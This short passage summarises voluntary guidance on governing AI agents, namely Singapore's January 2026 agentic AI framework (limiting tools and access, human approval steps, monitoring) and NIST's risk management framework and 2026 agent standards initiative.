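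Guidance from Singapore and the United States is voluntary, though a customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, decide which steps need human approval, and monitor the agent once it is in use. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dates from 2023 and doesn't deal specifically with agents that call tools. In February 2026 NIST began an initiative on standards for agents, including how to identify them and authorise what they do.
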